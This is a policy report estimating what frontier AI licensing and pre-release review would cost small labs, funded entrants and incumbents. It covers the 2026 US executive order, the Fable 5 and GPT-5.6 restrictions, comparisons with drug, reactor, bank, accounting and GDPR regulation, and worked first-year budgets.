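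The spending caused by the wait is what the developer would save if it could release the model at once. It includes servers reserved for customers who can't yet use them, sales and support staff with no product to sell or support, and engineers kept available to answer the authority's questions. Nobody seems to have measured this share of spending. If it were 20 per cent, a 30-day wait would cost the entrant about $16 million.

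The direct costs are mostly much smaller than the cost of waiting. The Future Society put evaluation and paperwork for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at €1.41 million (about $1.5 million). The entrant spends that much in 13 hours. If only 2 per cent of its spending were attributable to the wait, a 30-day wait would still cost as much as evaluation and paperwork. At 20 per cent, doubling the evaluation budget would pay for itself if it shortened the review by three days. Security is the exception. The Defense Department estimated first-year security costs of $25.4 million for a larger firm.

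The second part of the formula depends on how many customers are willing to wait. Suppose the entrant's model would have attracted customers worth $10 million a month, and 30 per cent of them choose a rival during a one-month review and stay there for a year. The entrant loses $36 million in sales. If serving those customers would have cost half that amount, it loses $18 million in profit. The other customers sign up a month late, which costs the entrant little if it can sell the model for a month longer than planned. If a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, the entrant also loses a month of their payments.

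Salvador's design adds a wait before training, when the developer may have less to do. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each for 30 days costs $14.4 million, which would add 30 per cent to the rental bill for a 100-day run. An incumbent can use its chips for experiments or to serve customers during the wait. A new lab that rented the chips for a single run may have to leave many of them idle.

### How quickly a model ages

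Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capability changed hands about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. If a model would have led for the usual seven weeks from the day it was finished, a 30-day review would leave it 19 days in the lead.

This assumes that rivals don't wait. If every developer had to wait 30 days, all releases would move back by the same amount and each model would hold the lead for as long as before. The delay would still hurt a model competing with products the rule didn't cover, such as models already on sale or from abroad.

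Few small labs ever hold the lead. They compete mainly on price, and their models lose value as the cost of matching them falls. On the trends Salvador cites, the cost of reaching a given capability falls 256-fold in four years, or about 11 per cent in 30 days, so a rival that started a month later could build an equally good model for that much less. This is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing most of a seven-week lead.

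### The June 2026 order

The United States began experimenting with pre-release review in 2026. A draft presidential order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump called off the signing of an earlier version, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

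For the entrant that spends $1 billion a year, the three periods would cost:

| Review period | Proposed or adopted by | All spending during the wait | If 20 per cent is attributable to the wait | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some industry officials | $38 million | $8 million | 29% |
| 30 days | The signed order | $82 million | $16 million | 61% |
| 90 days | The May draft | $247 million | $49 million | All of it |

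The process in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model it is still building. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

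The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that takes part can't work out its launch date from the text. The order also sets no computation or spending threshold that a newcomer could use to judge in advance whether its model is likely to be covered.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

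Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. The directive barring foreign nationals gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The withdrawal lasted 18 days, or 19 according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

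Withdrawing a product can cost more than delaying one, because customers have already built it into their work. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, has sued the government, alleging that losing access significantly affected its business. Anthropic still had older models to sell during those 18 days, which a funded entrant would not.

OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The company confirmed that the government had asked for it, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days into the restricted release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

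Both interruptions were shorter than the 30 days in the order. But as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, neither company could have known that at the start, and each interruption ended through informal negotiation. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less stable and less accountable than a statute.

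### A framework that few developers have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished by 1 August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It previewed the framework for a selected group of technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

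In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs while other developers work without knowing the rules.

By early December there was still no sign that the framework had been published. The clearest evidence that it exists in writing comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit seeking the framework records. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026),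 a report on an AI incident site.

The only account of the framework's contents is a leak to Axios by three people connected with the order. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises what they said. According to that summary, the review takes 30 days, which matches the order, and applies to closed models but not open-source ones. During the review, the developer's own employees have only limited use of the model.

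If the leak is accurate, a small lab that publishes its weights faces no wait. That removes the largest objection on behalf of such labs, but it also means that models nobody can withdraw after release go unreviewed. A developer of closed models would lose more than the order suggests, because AI companies use their newest models in their own work. If a new model made 500 engineers 10 per cent more productive, and each engineer cost $400,000 a year, losing the model for 30 days would cost about $1.6 million, as much as evaluation and paperwork. The wait might do more harm by delaying the start of the next model.

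### Licensing without rules

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without saying what a developer must do to get a licence. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he complains that the Fable dispute left him "no actual policy to criticize", and compares the case to a country that has drug companies but no drug regulator. The country's government invites the companies to submit their drugs for a voluntary safety check. After some patients end up in hospital, the government bans a drug indefinitely without making clear what would satisfy it.

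Ten days later, after the restriction on GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and that this seemed to include the administration.

In Ball's story, the company skips the voluntary check before it releases the drug. But in the real case, according to Mondaq, Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. If that is right, its co-operation did not protect it from an order a few days later, and a developer can't treat a finished review as permission to sell.

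Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reaches a similar conclusion from the left. He argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 with that threat in mind. OpenAI has said only that the government asked. The two cases, which happened within a month, show that the government can delay a release without a licensing statute. Neither company refused for long, so the cases don't show what would happen to one that kept refusing.

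The government had a serious reason to act. Mythos had reportedly found security holes in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Amazon's researchers then got a model of the same class to describe restricted cyberattack methods, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Treasury Secretary, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. David Sacks, the administration's former lead AI adviser, said officials imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model.

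Anthropic said the problem was one narrow way around its safeguards, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases. Officials reportedly wanted the company to find and patch every such weakness before release. Anthropic and independent security researchers consider that impossible, because no safeguard holds against every request. A licence with that condition would make developers wait indefinitely, whatever its official deadline.

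The delay caused by a review can also be useful, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Under the order, trusted partners get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure, and a new clearinghouse co-ordinates the patching of software. If a model can find holes that attackers would exploit, a month's head start helps the defenders even if the testers learn nothing new. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, defended the order as a way "to balance innovation and security", according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. But delay also harms security if it gives foreign developers time to catch up.

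Security is a reason to review models before release, but not to keep secret who must go through a review. De Mooy accepts that checking these models before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that the US government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Published thresholds for AI would let developers know which capabilities trigger a review, without showing attackers how the government tests for them.

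### Why an uncertain wait can cost a newcomer more

If a review always takes 30 days, a developer can arrange for its servers to start on day 31, schedule its advertising and tell customers when to expect the model. If the length of the review is uncertain, the developer has to choose between paying for servers it may not need yet and having none when approval comes.

Suppose the review takes 10 days half the time and 50 days the other half, so that the average is still 30. A developer that reserves 5,000 chips from day 10, at $2 an hour each, pays $240,000 for every day they sit idle. Half the time it pays for 40 idle days, so the uncertainty costs it $4.8 million on average. An incumbent can use the chips for the products it already sells while it waits.

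Running out of money is a worse danger. An entrant with $150 million left, spending $2.74 million a day, can last 55 days. It would have $68 million left after a fixed 30-day review. If the review instead takes 20 days nine times in ten and 120 days the other time, the average is still 30 days, but the entrant has a one-in-ten chance of running out of cash before the decision, unless investors put in more money on terms of their choosing. Anthropic, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, would be barely affected by the difference.

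Investors would have to price that risk before they put money in. The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* described the administration's case-by-case interventions in June as a source of major uncertainty. The industry's later voluntary commitments didn't remove that uncertainty. They set out what the companies must do but not when, how or on what grounds the government can step in, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

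Unpublished requirements also make a failed review more likely. If each review took 30 days, and nine out of ten models needed a second one, as The Future Society assumed at 10^26 FLOP, the average wait would be 57 days. A developer that had seen the framework and cut its chance of failure to 20 per cent would wait 36 days on average. For the entrant above, the 21-day difference would cost about $12 million if 20 per cent of its spending were attributable to the wait. Both failure rates are assumptions, but under them, knowing the test in advance can be worth more than the evaluation costs.

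Incumbents also find it easier to negotiate. Within a week of the Fable order, Anthropic and the White House were reportedly drafting a joint framework for judging security risks. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". A newcomer may not know whom to contact. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

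The current system may hurt newcomers less than this suggests. It is aimed at models with advanced cyber abilities, which few new developers can build, and a newcomer whose model isn't covered can sell it while an incumbent's model waits for approval. Officials with discretion can also decide quickly. GPT-5.6 took 12 days, whereas formal licensing of drugs and reactors can take months or years.

A deadline would help a newcomer most if missing it had consequences for the government. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, a developer could release its model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline, which would cap the wait. The cap would be weaker if the agency could restart the review period by asking for more evidence, or if it rejected models it had not finished testing.

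Ball proposes that government-certified auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework, according to a summary by the AI education company SmarterX. A lab in good standing could then release new models without seeking approval each time. Established labs that release several models a year would avoid the most waiting. A newcomer would still need its first audit, and if the law required a pass before any release, its only model would have to wait.

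## What licensing costs small firms in other industries

No AI developer has yet had to pay for a statutory licence, but drug makers, reactor designers and banks have needed government approval for decades. Economists and auditors have measured some of what approval costs smaller firms in these industries. They have also studied accounting and data-protection rules, which impose fixed costs on companies without requiring prior approval.

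### How a fixed cost can help an incumbent

If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, an incumbent with 10 million paying customers spends 50 cents per customer, while a small lab with 250,000 spends $20. If the two sell similar products, the lab can't raise its price by $20 without losing customers, so it has to accept a lower profit or leave the market.

The incumbent may even end up better off. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. In this example, the incumbent gains if the lab's difficulties let it charge each customer more than 50 cents extra a year. If it charged $1 extra and lost no customers, it would collect an additional $10 million and pay $5 million. If cheap foreign or open-weight models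 kept it from raising its price, it would lose the $5 million.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why governments might adopt such rules. A few firms with a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so Stigler expected industries with enough political influence to use the state to keep newcomers out.

These theories describe an incentive but don't show that any particular company is acting on it. Anthropic's proposal for federal law, for example, would exempt developers with modest AI revenue and research spending, so it wouldn't add to a small lab's costs. It could still raise costs for an entrant that spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

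### Drugs

Drug approval is the closest of these cases to a frontier AI licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each new drug before its maker can sell it, and the maker pays for the tests. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application with clinical data costs $4.6 million in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. Companies also pay an annual programme fee of $416,857 on approved drugs.

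The application fee would add 77 per cent to the cost of a $6 million training run, but it is only about half a per cent of the median cost of bringing a new drug to market. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated that cost in 2020 at $985 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Much of the rest pays for clinical trials, which the FDA requires, although a responsible company would run some of them anyway.

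The FDA waives the fee for a small business's first drug application, according to the agency's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*. The business must have fewer than 500 employees, including those of any company that controls it. The waiver saves the company $4.6 million without weakening the review, but the company still has to pay for the clinical trials.

Under a similar headcount test for AI, a start-up with 100 employees and $1 billion from investors would qualify, but a struggling company with 600 employees would not. For medical devices, the FDA uses revenue instead. Companies with revenue of $100 million or less pay reduced fees, and those with $30 million or less pay nothing for their first premarket application. A start-up with investor funding but no sales would pass that test too.

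The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of formally accepting the application, or six months for drugs that get priority. A published target helps a newcomer plan its launch, although research that Salvador cites suggests experienced applicants still get faster decisions. Waiting is less risky for a drug maker than for an AI developer, because patents stop rivals from selling a copy in the meantime.

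### Reactors

NuScale Power, which had no reactor on the market, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016 to certify its design for a small reactor. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule, but did not issue the final certification until January 2023 (Fortune, 2023), six years after the application.

The review used more than a quarter of a million hours of NRC staff time and cost NuScale about $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021). NuScale said it had also spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The fees were about an eighth of the combined total, but some of the preparation was engineering that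 any reactor would need, so only part of that spending is a compliance cost.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval of NuScale's design to more than $400 million that the department had spent on small reactors since 2014.

NuScale's reactor was expensive to review despite its small size. The NRC reports that its staff spent between 108,000 and 257,104 hours on each of six design certifications, averaging 179,395. NuScale's review was near the top of that range, even though the other certified designs were large conventional reactors. New features of the design disrupted the usual order of work. For example, it was the first design that did not depend on safety-grade electrical power, so reviewers couldn't judge the chapter on electricity until they had finished several others. A small lab with an unusual model could face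 the same problem, since evaluators would have less experience to draw on.

The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) attributes some of the cost to both NuScale and the NRC. NuScale applied before it had finished testing some of its safety features, and redesigned a valve system in the middle of the review. It asked for 60 days to answer each set of questions instead of the 30 the NRC had proposed, and met the 60-day deadline about 70 per cent of the time. The NRC never gave NuScale an estimate of the staff hours it would pay for, and exceeded its own internal estimates before managers noticed.

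NuScale wanted a formal way to appeal NRC staff's interpretations of the rules. The NRC declined, saying that applicants could already raise disputes with senior managers or the commissioners and that a new process would take up both sides' time. An AI developer would probably have more to dispute, because AI evaluators haven't had the decades that reactor engineers have had to agree on tests.

Some developers think the fees do some good, because they discourage frivolous applications that would take up the regulator's time. Caroline Cochran, a co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, told a webinar of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, that fees should not fall so low that companies apply just for publicity, Reuters Events reported. But Peter Hastings of Kairos Power said his company had paid $2 million before its formal review began, for a demonstration reactor that would never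 earn revenue.

The government has since reduced the fees for newcomers. In June, NRC (2026) announced caps on many licensing fees and set the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors at $154, compared with the standard $337. A review taking 250,000 hours would cost them about $39 million instead of $84 million. The reduced rate doesn't lower the agency's own cost of doing the review, and Congress excludes $19.4 million of the agency's costs this year from what it must recover in fees, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency left fixed deadlines for its decisions to a later rule.

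NuScale's approvals have commercial value. In May 2025, the NRC approved a second NuScale design two months ahead of schedule, and Utility Dive noted that NuScale was the only company with an approved small modular reactor. But a customer still needs further permits to build one, and getting them can take 30 months or longer. Backers of the first planned plant cancelled it despite NuScale's approved design and a federal award of up to $1.355 billion over ten years, according to *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights.

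### Banks

The United States chartered an average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Two studies by Federal Reserve economists attribute most of the fall to causes other than the post-crisis regulations that many people blamed.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, modelled investors' decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They concluded that at least 75 per cent of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. Regulation did not necessarily cause the rest, and they found its separate effect harder to measure.

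Interest rates later rose and the economy recovered, but few new banks appeared. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, think technology is the main reason. They compared the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with growth, interest rates, population changes, investment in information technology and measures of regulation. Technology had the largest effect. Online services let an established bank reach customers far from its branches, so there are fewer places where a new local bank would face little competition.

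With every factor at its 2023 level, their model predicts 16 new banks a year. It predicts four more if the volume of federal regulation falls by one standard deviation, and seven more if the capital a bank has to raise before opening falls by one standard deviation. The article gives the combined gain as 13 banks in one place and as five or six in another. The figure of 13 fits its method, in which the two effects multiply, but even 13 more banks would leave the total far below 185.

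The model measures regulation crudely, by counting pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy and not only banking. Investment in information technology has grown for decades, so its estimated effect may partly reflect other gradual changes, including the accumulation of banking rules. When Jones and colleagues added customers' use of digital banking to the model, technology investment no longer had a significant effect. The results are good evidence that deregulation alone would not bring back the old numbers, but weak evidence of how much regulation matters.

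A bank charter covers a company rather than a product, so a bank applies once and can then operate for decades. The federal charter for AI companies that Representative Jayapal has outlined would be closer to a bank charter than to a licence for each model. A bank can also lend or invest the capital its regulator requires, so its founders keep some use of that money, while an AI developer never gets back what it spends on a safety case.

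### Accounting rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is more like the audits in some AI bills than like a licence. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts reliable. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment, but it now exempts many small and newly listed companies.

In early figures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, and those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to a 2006 GAO study that Fox News reported. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces the figures for the companies in between, and fees fall as a share of revenue with each step up in size. These fees cover the whole audit, however, and small companies would pay proportionately more for an audit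 even without the act.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives a closer estimate of the cost of the rule itself by following 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it, then roughly levelled off. It had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors to start early. The sample is too small to represent all public companies.

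Audit fees are only part of the cost. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 in audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs. That $900,000 total is close to Representative Ann Wagner's claim, reported by Ho (2025), that the auditor's check can cost a small company more than $1 million a year.

Larger companies still pay more in total, because they are more complicated. In a 2023 survey of more than 500 people at companies that comply with the act, the internal cost of compliance averaged about $700,000 for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. An AI developer with one model and one office might likewise need less auditing than one with dozens of products, if the auditor adjusts the work to the developer's complexity.

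The burden can also grow even if the rule doesn't change. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. Officials at the audit regulator replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Auditors whose own work is inspected have a reason to document more each year. An AI verifier that could lose its licence for approving an unsafe model would have the same reason.

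The evidence on whether the exemption helps small firms is mixed. Biotechnology companies told regulators they had spent the savings on scientists and clinical trials, and one study found that companies invested more in research after Congress relaxed the rules in 2012. But other studies that GAO reviewed found that newly listed companies with the exemption sold their shares at larger discounts, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for less reliable information. A company that pays for the check may therefore recover some of the cost when it raises money.

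Exempt young companies also had to correct serious errors in their accounts more often, at a rate of 4 per cent a year between 2014 and 2016. The rate for other small exempt companies was 2.5 per cent, slightly lower than for mid-sized companies that had the auditor's check. This suggests that inexperience explains the difference better than the exemption does. Even when auditors do check, they miss a lot. In one study of companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had given only 34 per cent an adverse opinion on their controls beforehand.

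Opinion on widening the exemption has split along the same lines. In 2011, Securities and Exchange Commission staff found no specific evidence that the savings for companies worth $75 million to $250 million would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). Whitehouse (2017) reports on a later study suggesting that investors were no better off when smaller companies were exempt.

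### Data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and threatens large fines. It does not require approval before a product is released, so its effects on small firms come from compliance costs and fear of penalties rather than from licensing delays.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. These figures overstate what users lost if most of the apps that disappeared had few users. Even so, they estimated from a model that consumers' long-run loss was about a third of the value they got from apps.

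Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to the EU. Exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 per cent on average. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018 the effect had faded overall, but it persisted in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention. Business customers could likewise respond to AI licensing by choosing a large developer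 because they expect it to keep its approval.

### What carries over to AI

The dollar amounts vary too much across these industries to apply to AI developers. A reactor developer's fees alone would pay for more than ten $6 million training runs, while complying with the accounting rule costs less than one researcher's salary in some years. The table compares the features that determine how burdensome each cost is.

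| | Measured cost | Wait | How long the product or permission lasts | Cost of entry without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | $4.6 million fee (FDA), plus trials | Ten-month target | Years, under patent | Hard to separate from the required trials |
| Reactor design | About $70 million in fees (Reuters Events) and over $500 million in preparation (World Nuclear News) | 42 months for the technical review | Decades | Very high, since a first plant had a federal award of up to $1.355 billion |
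| Bank charter | Capital before opening | Longer when regulators ask for more detail | Decades | Staff, premises and technology |
| Accounting check | $219,000 rise in the median audit fee (GAO) | None | Repeated every year | The cost of listing shares |
| Frontier AI licence | Unknown | Up to 30 days in the voluntary US review | Months to a few years | From under $6 million to $490 million for a training run |

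A short review can be as burdensome as a long one if the product sells for only a short time. A 42-month review takes up about 9 per cent of the 40 years that a new US reactor's first operating licence lasts, and a 10-month review takes up 7 per cent of 12 years of drug sales, if cheaper copies arrive after that. For an AI model that sells for one year, a 30-day review takes up 8 per cent. By this measure, it is about as burdensome as the reviews that reactor and drug developers complain about. If a model had to wait 42 months, rivals could match it for about 1/128 of the original cost by the time it came out, on the trends that Salvador cites. Mark and Scher use the FDA and the NRC as templates for AI approval, but they too warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

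Application fees also understate the burden. They made up about half a per cent of the cost of a drug and an eighth of NuScale's costs, because most of the money went on producing evidence. If an AI authority waived its fee for small labs, they would still have to pay for the evaluations and security, which would make up most of their costs.

Governments have given small firms two kinds of relief. The FDA's waiver lowers the fee for a review without changing the standard, while the accounting exemption removes the outside check. Removing the check is easier to justify when the people at risk are investors who can demand a lower share price in return. A dangerous model could harm people who never chose to deal with its developer and who have no such protection. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, paying for a small lab's review is therefore easier to defend than exempting the lab from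 it.

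## Worked budgets for a small lab, a funded entrant and an incumbent

Nobody has published the full cost of a licence, but adding the separate costs of tests, paperwork, security, filters and waiting gives a rough first-year total. That total is $2 million to $12.5 million for a small lab, $4 million to $113 million for a new developer that spends $1 billion a year, and $3 million to $189 million for an incumbent. The three developers are hypothetical, and the estimates assume they all need the same licence, although current laws and proposals would exempt many small developers.

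### What the staff would cost

The Future Society took its salaries from 2023. More recent job adverts give a wider picture:

- For evaluation work, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* offers $300,000 to $405,000 a year, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* offers $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares. At the non-profit METR, a research post pays $250,000 to $450,000.
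- For security, Anthropic offers application security engineers $300,000 to $405,000. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, a more senior post that includes protecting model weights, offers $405,000 to $485,000. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* goes up to $579,000.
- For compliance, Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* offers €200,000 to €255,000 in Dublin, and staff who handle government security requirements at Anthropic get $255,000 to $270,000. An advert on hotfix.jobs offers an in-house lawyer for AI regulation $335,000 to $385,000.

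The Future Society assumed €424,906 for researchers, which is still about right. Its €200,000 for legal and operations staff is at or below the bottom of the pay range in every compliance job advert.

These figures are mostly base pay, and employers also pay for benefits, taxes, offices and often shares. AVERI, an AI-auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, wants $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. That is $929,000 per person, or $464,000 each per year if the money has to last two years.

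The size of these teams is harder to establish, because small labs don't seem to publish it. The best clue comes from Reflection AI, a new American developer of open-weight models. It calls itself a "small, fast-moving team" and is still working out how to do safety and evaluation. Reflection's *Member of Technical Staff* makes one role responsible for classifiers, API safeguards and evaluations of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk. Larger companies would probably divide this work among several teams. Even Anthropic wants its compliance officer to design the programme and build "a small team" later. The team sizes in the budgets are therefore assumptions: two evaluators and one compliance officer at the small lab, five evaluators and three compliance officers at the entrant, and five and ten at the incumbent, in addition to its existing staff.

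### Three developers

The small lab spends $6 million on its final training run, about what DeepSeek reported for V3. Its development cost is $24 million, about four times as much, the ratio calculated for GPT-4 from the work of Cottier and colleagues. It spends $50 million a year. Of this, $40 million goes to research computing, which is within the range extrapolated for DeepSeek. The rest is assumed to be $5 million for running its model for customers and $5 million for 20 staff. The lab has sales of $10 million a year, releases one model a year and does not publish the weights.

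The funded entrant spends $1 billion a year and has no revenue. It spends a tenth of that, $100 million, on a final run, close to the 9.6 per cent of research computing that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024. At the same four-to-one ratio of development cost to final run, its development cost is $400 million. It expects sales of $10 million a month after release and would spend half of that on serving customers, as in the earlier example of delay.

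The incumbent's final run costs $500 million, about as much as Grok 4's, and its development cost is $2 billion. Its yearly spending is based on Anthropic's. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies spending of about $17 billion in six months, or $34 billion a year. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion. Using that figure instead would make each cost 2.7 times as large a share of yearly spending.

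### From a light licence to a strict one

The low case assumes a light licence with modest tests, a basic security certificate, an efficient filter and a two-week review. The high case assumes extensive tests, strong security, an expensive filter and a 90-day review, which is the limit in the May draft of the presidential order. Euro figures are converted at $1.08 per euro, the rate The Future Society used.

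**Evaluation and audit.** The low values are The Future Society's figures for internal and external evaluations, about $0.5 million for a 10^24 FLOP model and $1.1 million for a 10^26 FLOP model. The high values start with $1.56 million of costs worked out earlier: $255,000 for computation at the prices Hugging Face and Epoch AI reported, $900,000 for experts to attempt the same tasks, $270,000 for a yearly audit, and $135,000 for choosing the risks and attacking the safeguards. Evaluators add $0.7 million to this at the small lab and $2.2 million at the other two. The developer's budget includes computation because outside evaluators may not pay for it. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's code of practice calls for developers of systemic-risk models to give outside evaluators free access.

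Some proposed arrangements are much stricter than one audit a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published with AVERI's launch, sets out four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of the top level.

The low value for paperwork is The Future Society's €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The high value adds compliance staff at the middle of Anthropic's range for government work, and one lawyer, or two at the incumbent.

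**Security.** The light licence requires the Defense Department's Level 2 certificate, plus one application security engineer each at the small lab and the entrant. The strict licence requires Level 3, budgeted at the department's cost figure for a small or larger firm, depending on the developer's size.

**Access restriction.** Building a filter and its supporting systems takes two engineers six months. The filter then adds 1 per cent to the cost of running the model if it performs like Anthropic's newer system, or 23.7 per cent if it performs like the older one. Customer checks cost $100,000 to $326,000. The incumbent already has filters, so its low estimate is zero. Its high estimate assumes that the authority requires another layer costing 1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on serving customers, which is $4.8 billion a year based on first-half figures from Tom's Hardware.

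**Delay.** For the small lab and the entrant, the wait lasts 14 to 90 days, and 2 to 20 per cent of their spending in that time is counted as a cost of the delay. In the high case, they also lose 30 per cent of their customers for a year, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit. The incumbent can move its staff and chips to other work, so its cost is lost sales, assumed to be 0.1 to 1 per cent during the wait. The calculation uses the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz cites for Anthropic, of which about 66 per cent would remain after serving costs, partner fees and marketing.

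| | Small lab | Funded entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and audit | $0.5–2.3 million | $1.1–3.8 million | $1.1–3.8 million |
| Paperwork | $0.4–1.0 million | $0.4–1.5 million | $0.4–3.7 million |
| Security | $0.5–3.3 million | $0.5–25.4 million | $0.1–25.4 million |
| Access restriction | $0.6–2.0 million | $1.2–15.0 million | $0–48 million |
| Delay | $0.04–4.0 million | $0.8–67 million | $1.7–108 million |
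| **Total, first year** | **$2.0–12.5 million** | **$3.9–113 million** | **$3.3–189 million** |
| Share of final training run | 33–208% | 4–113% | 0.7–38% |
| Share of development cost | 8–52% | 1–28% | 0.2–9% |
| Share of yearly spending | 4–25% | 0.4–11% | 0.01–0.6% |

Rounding explains small differences between the rows and the totals.

### How the comparison changes the answer

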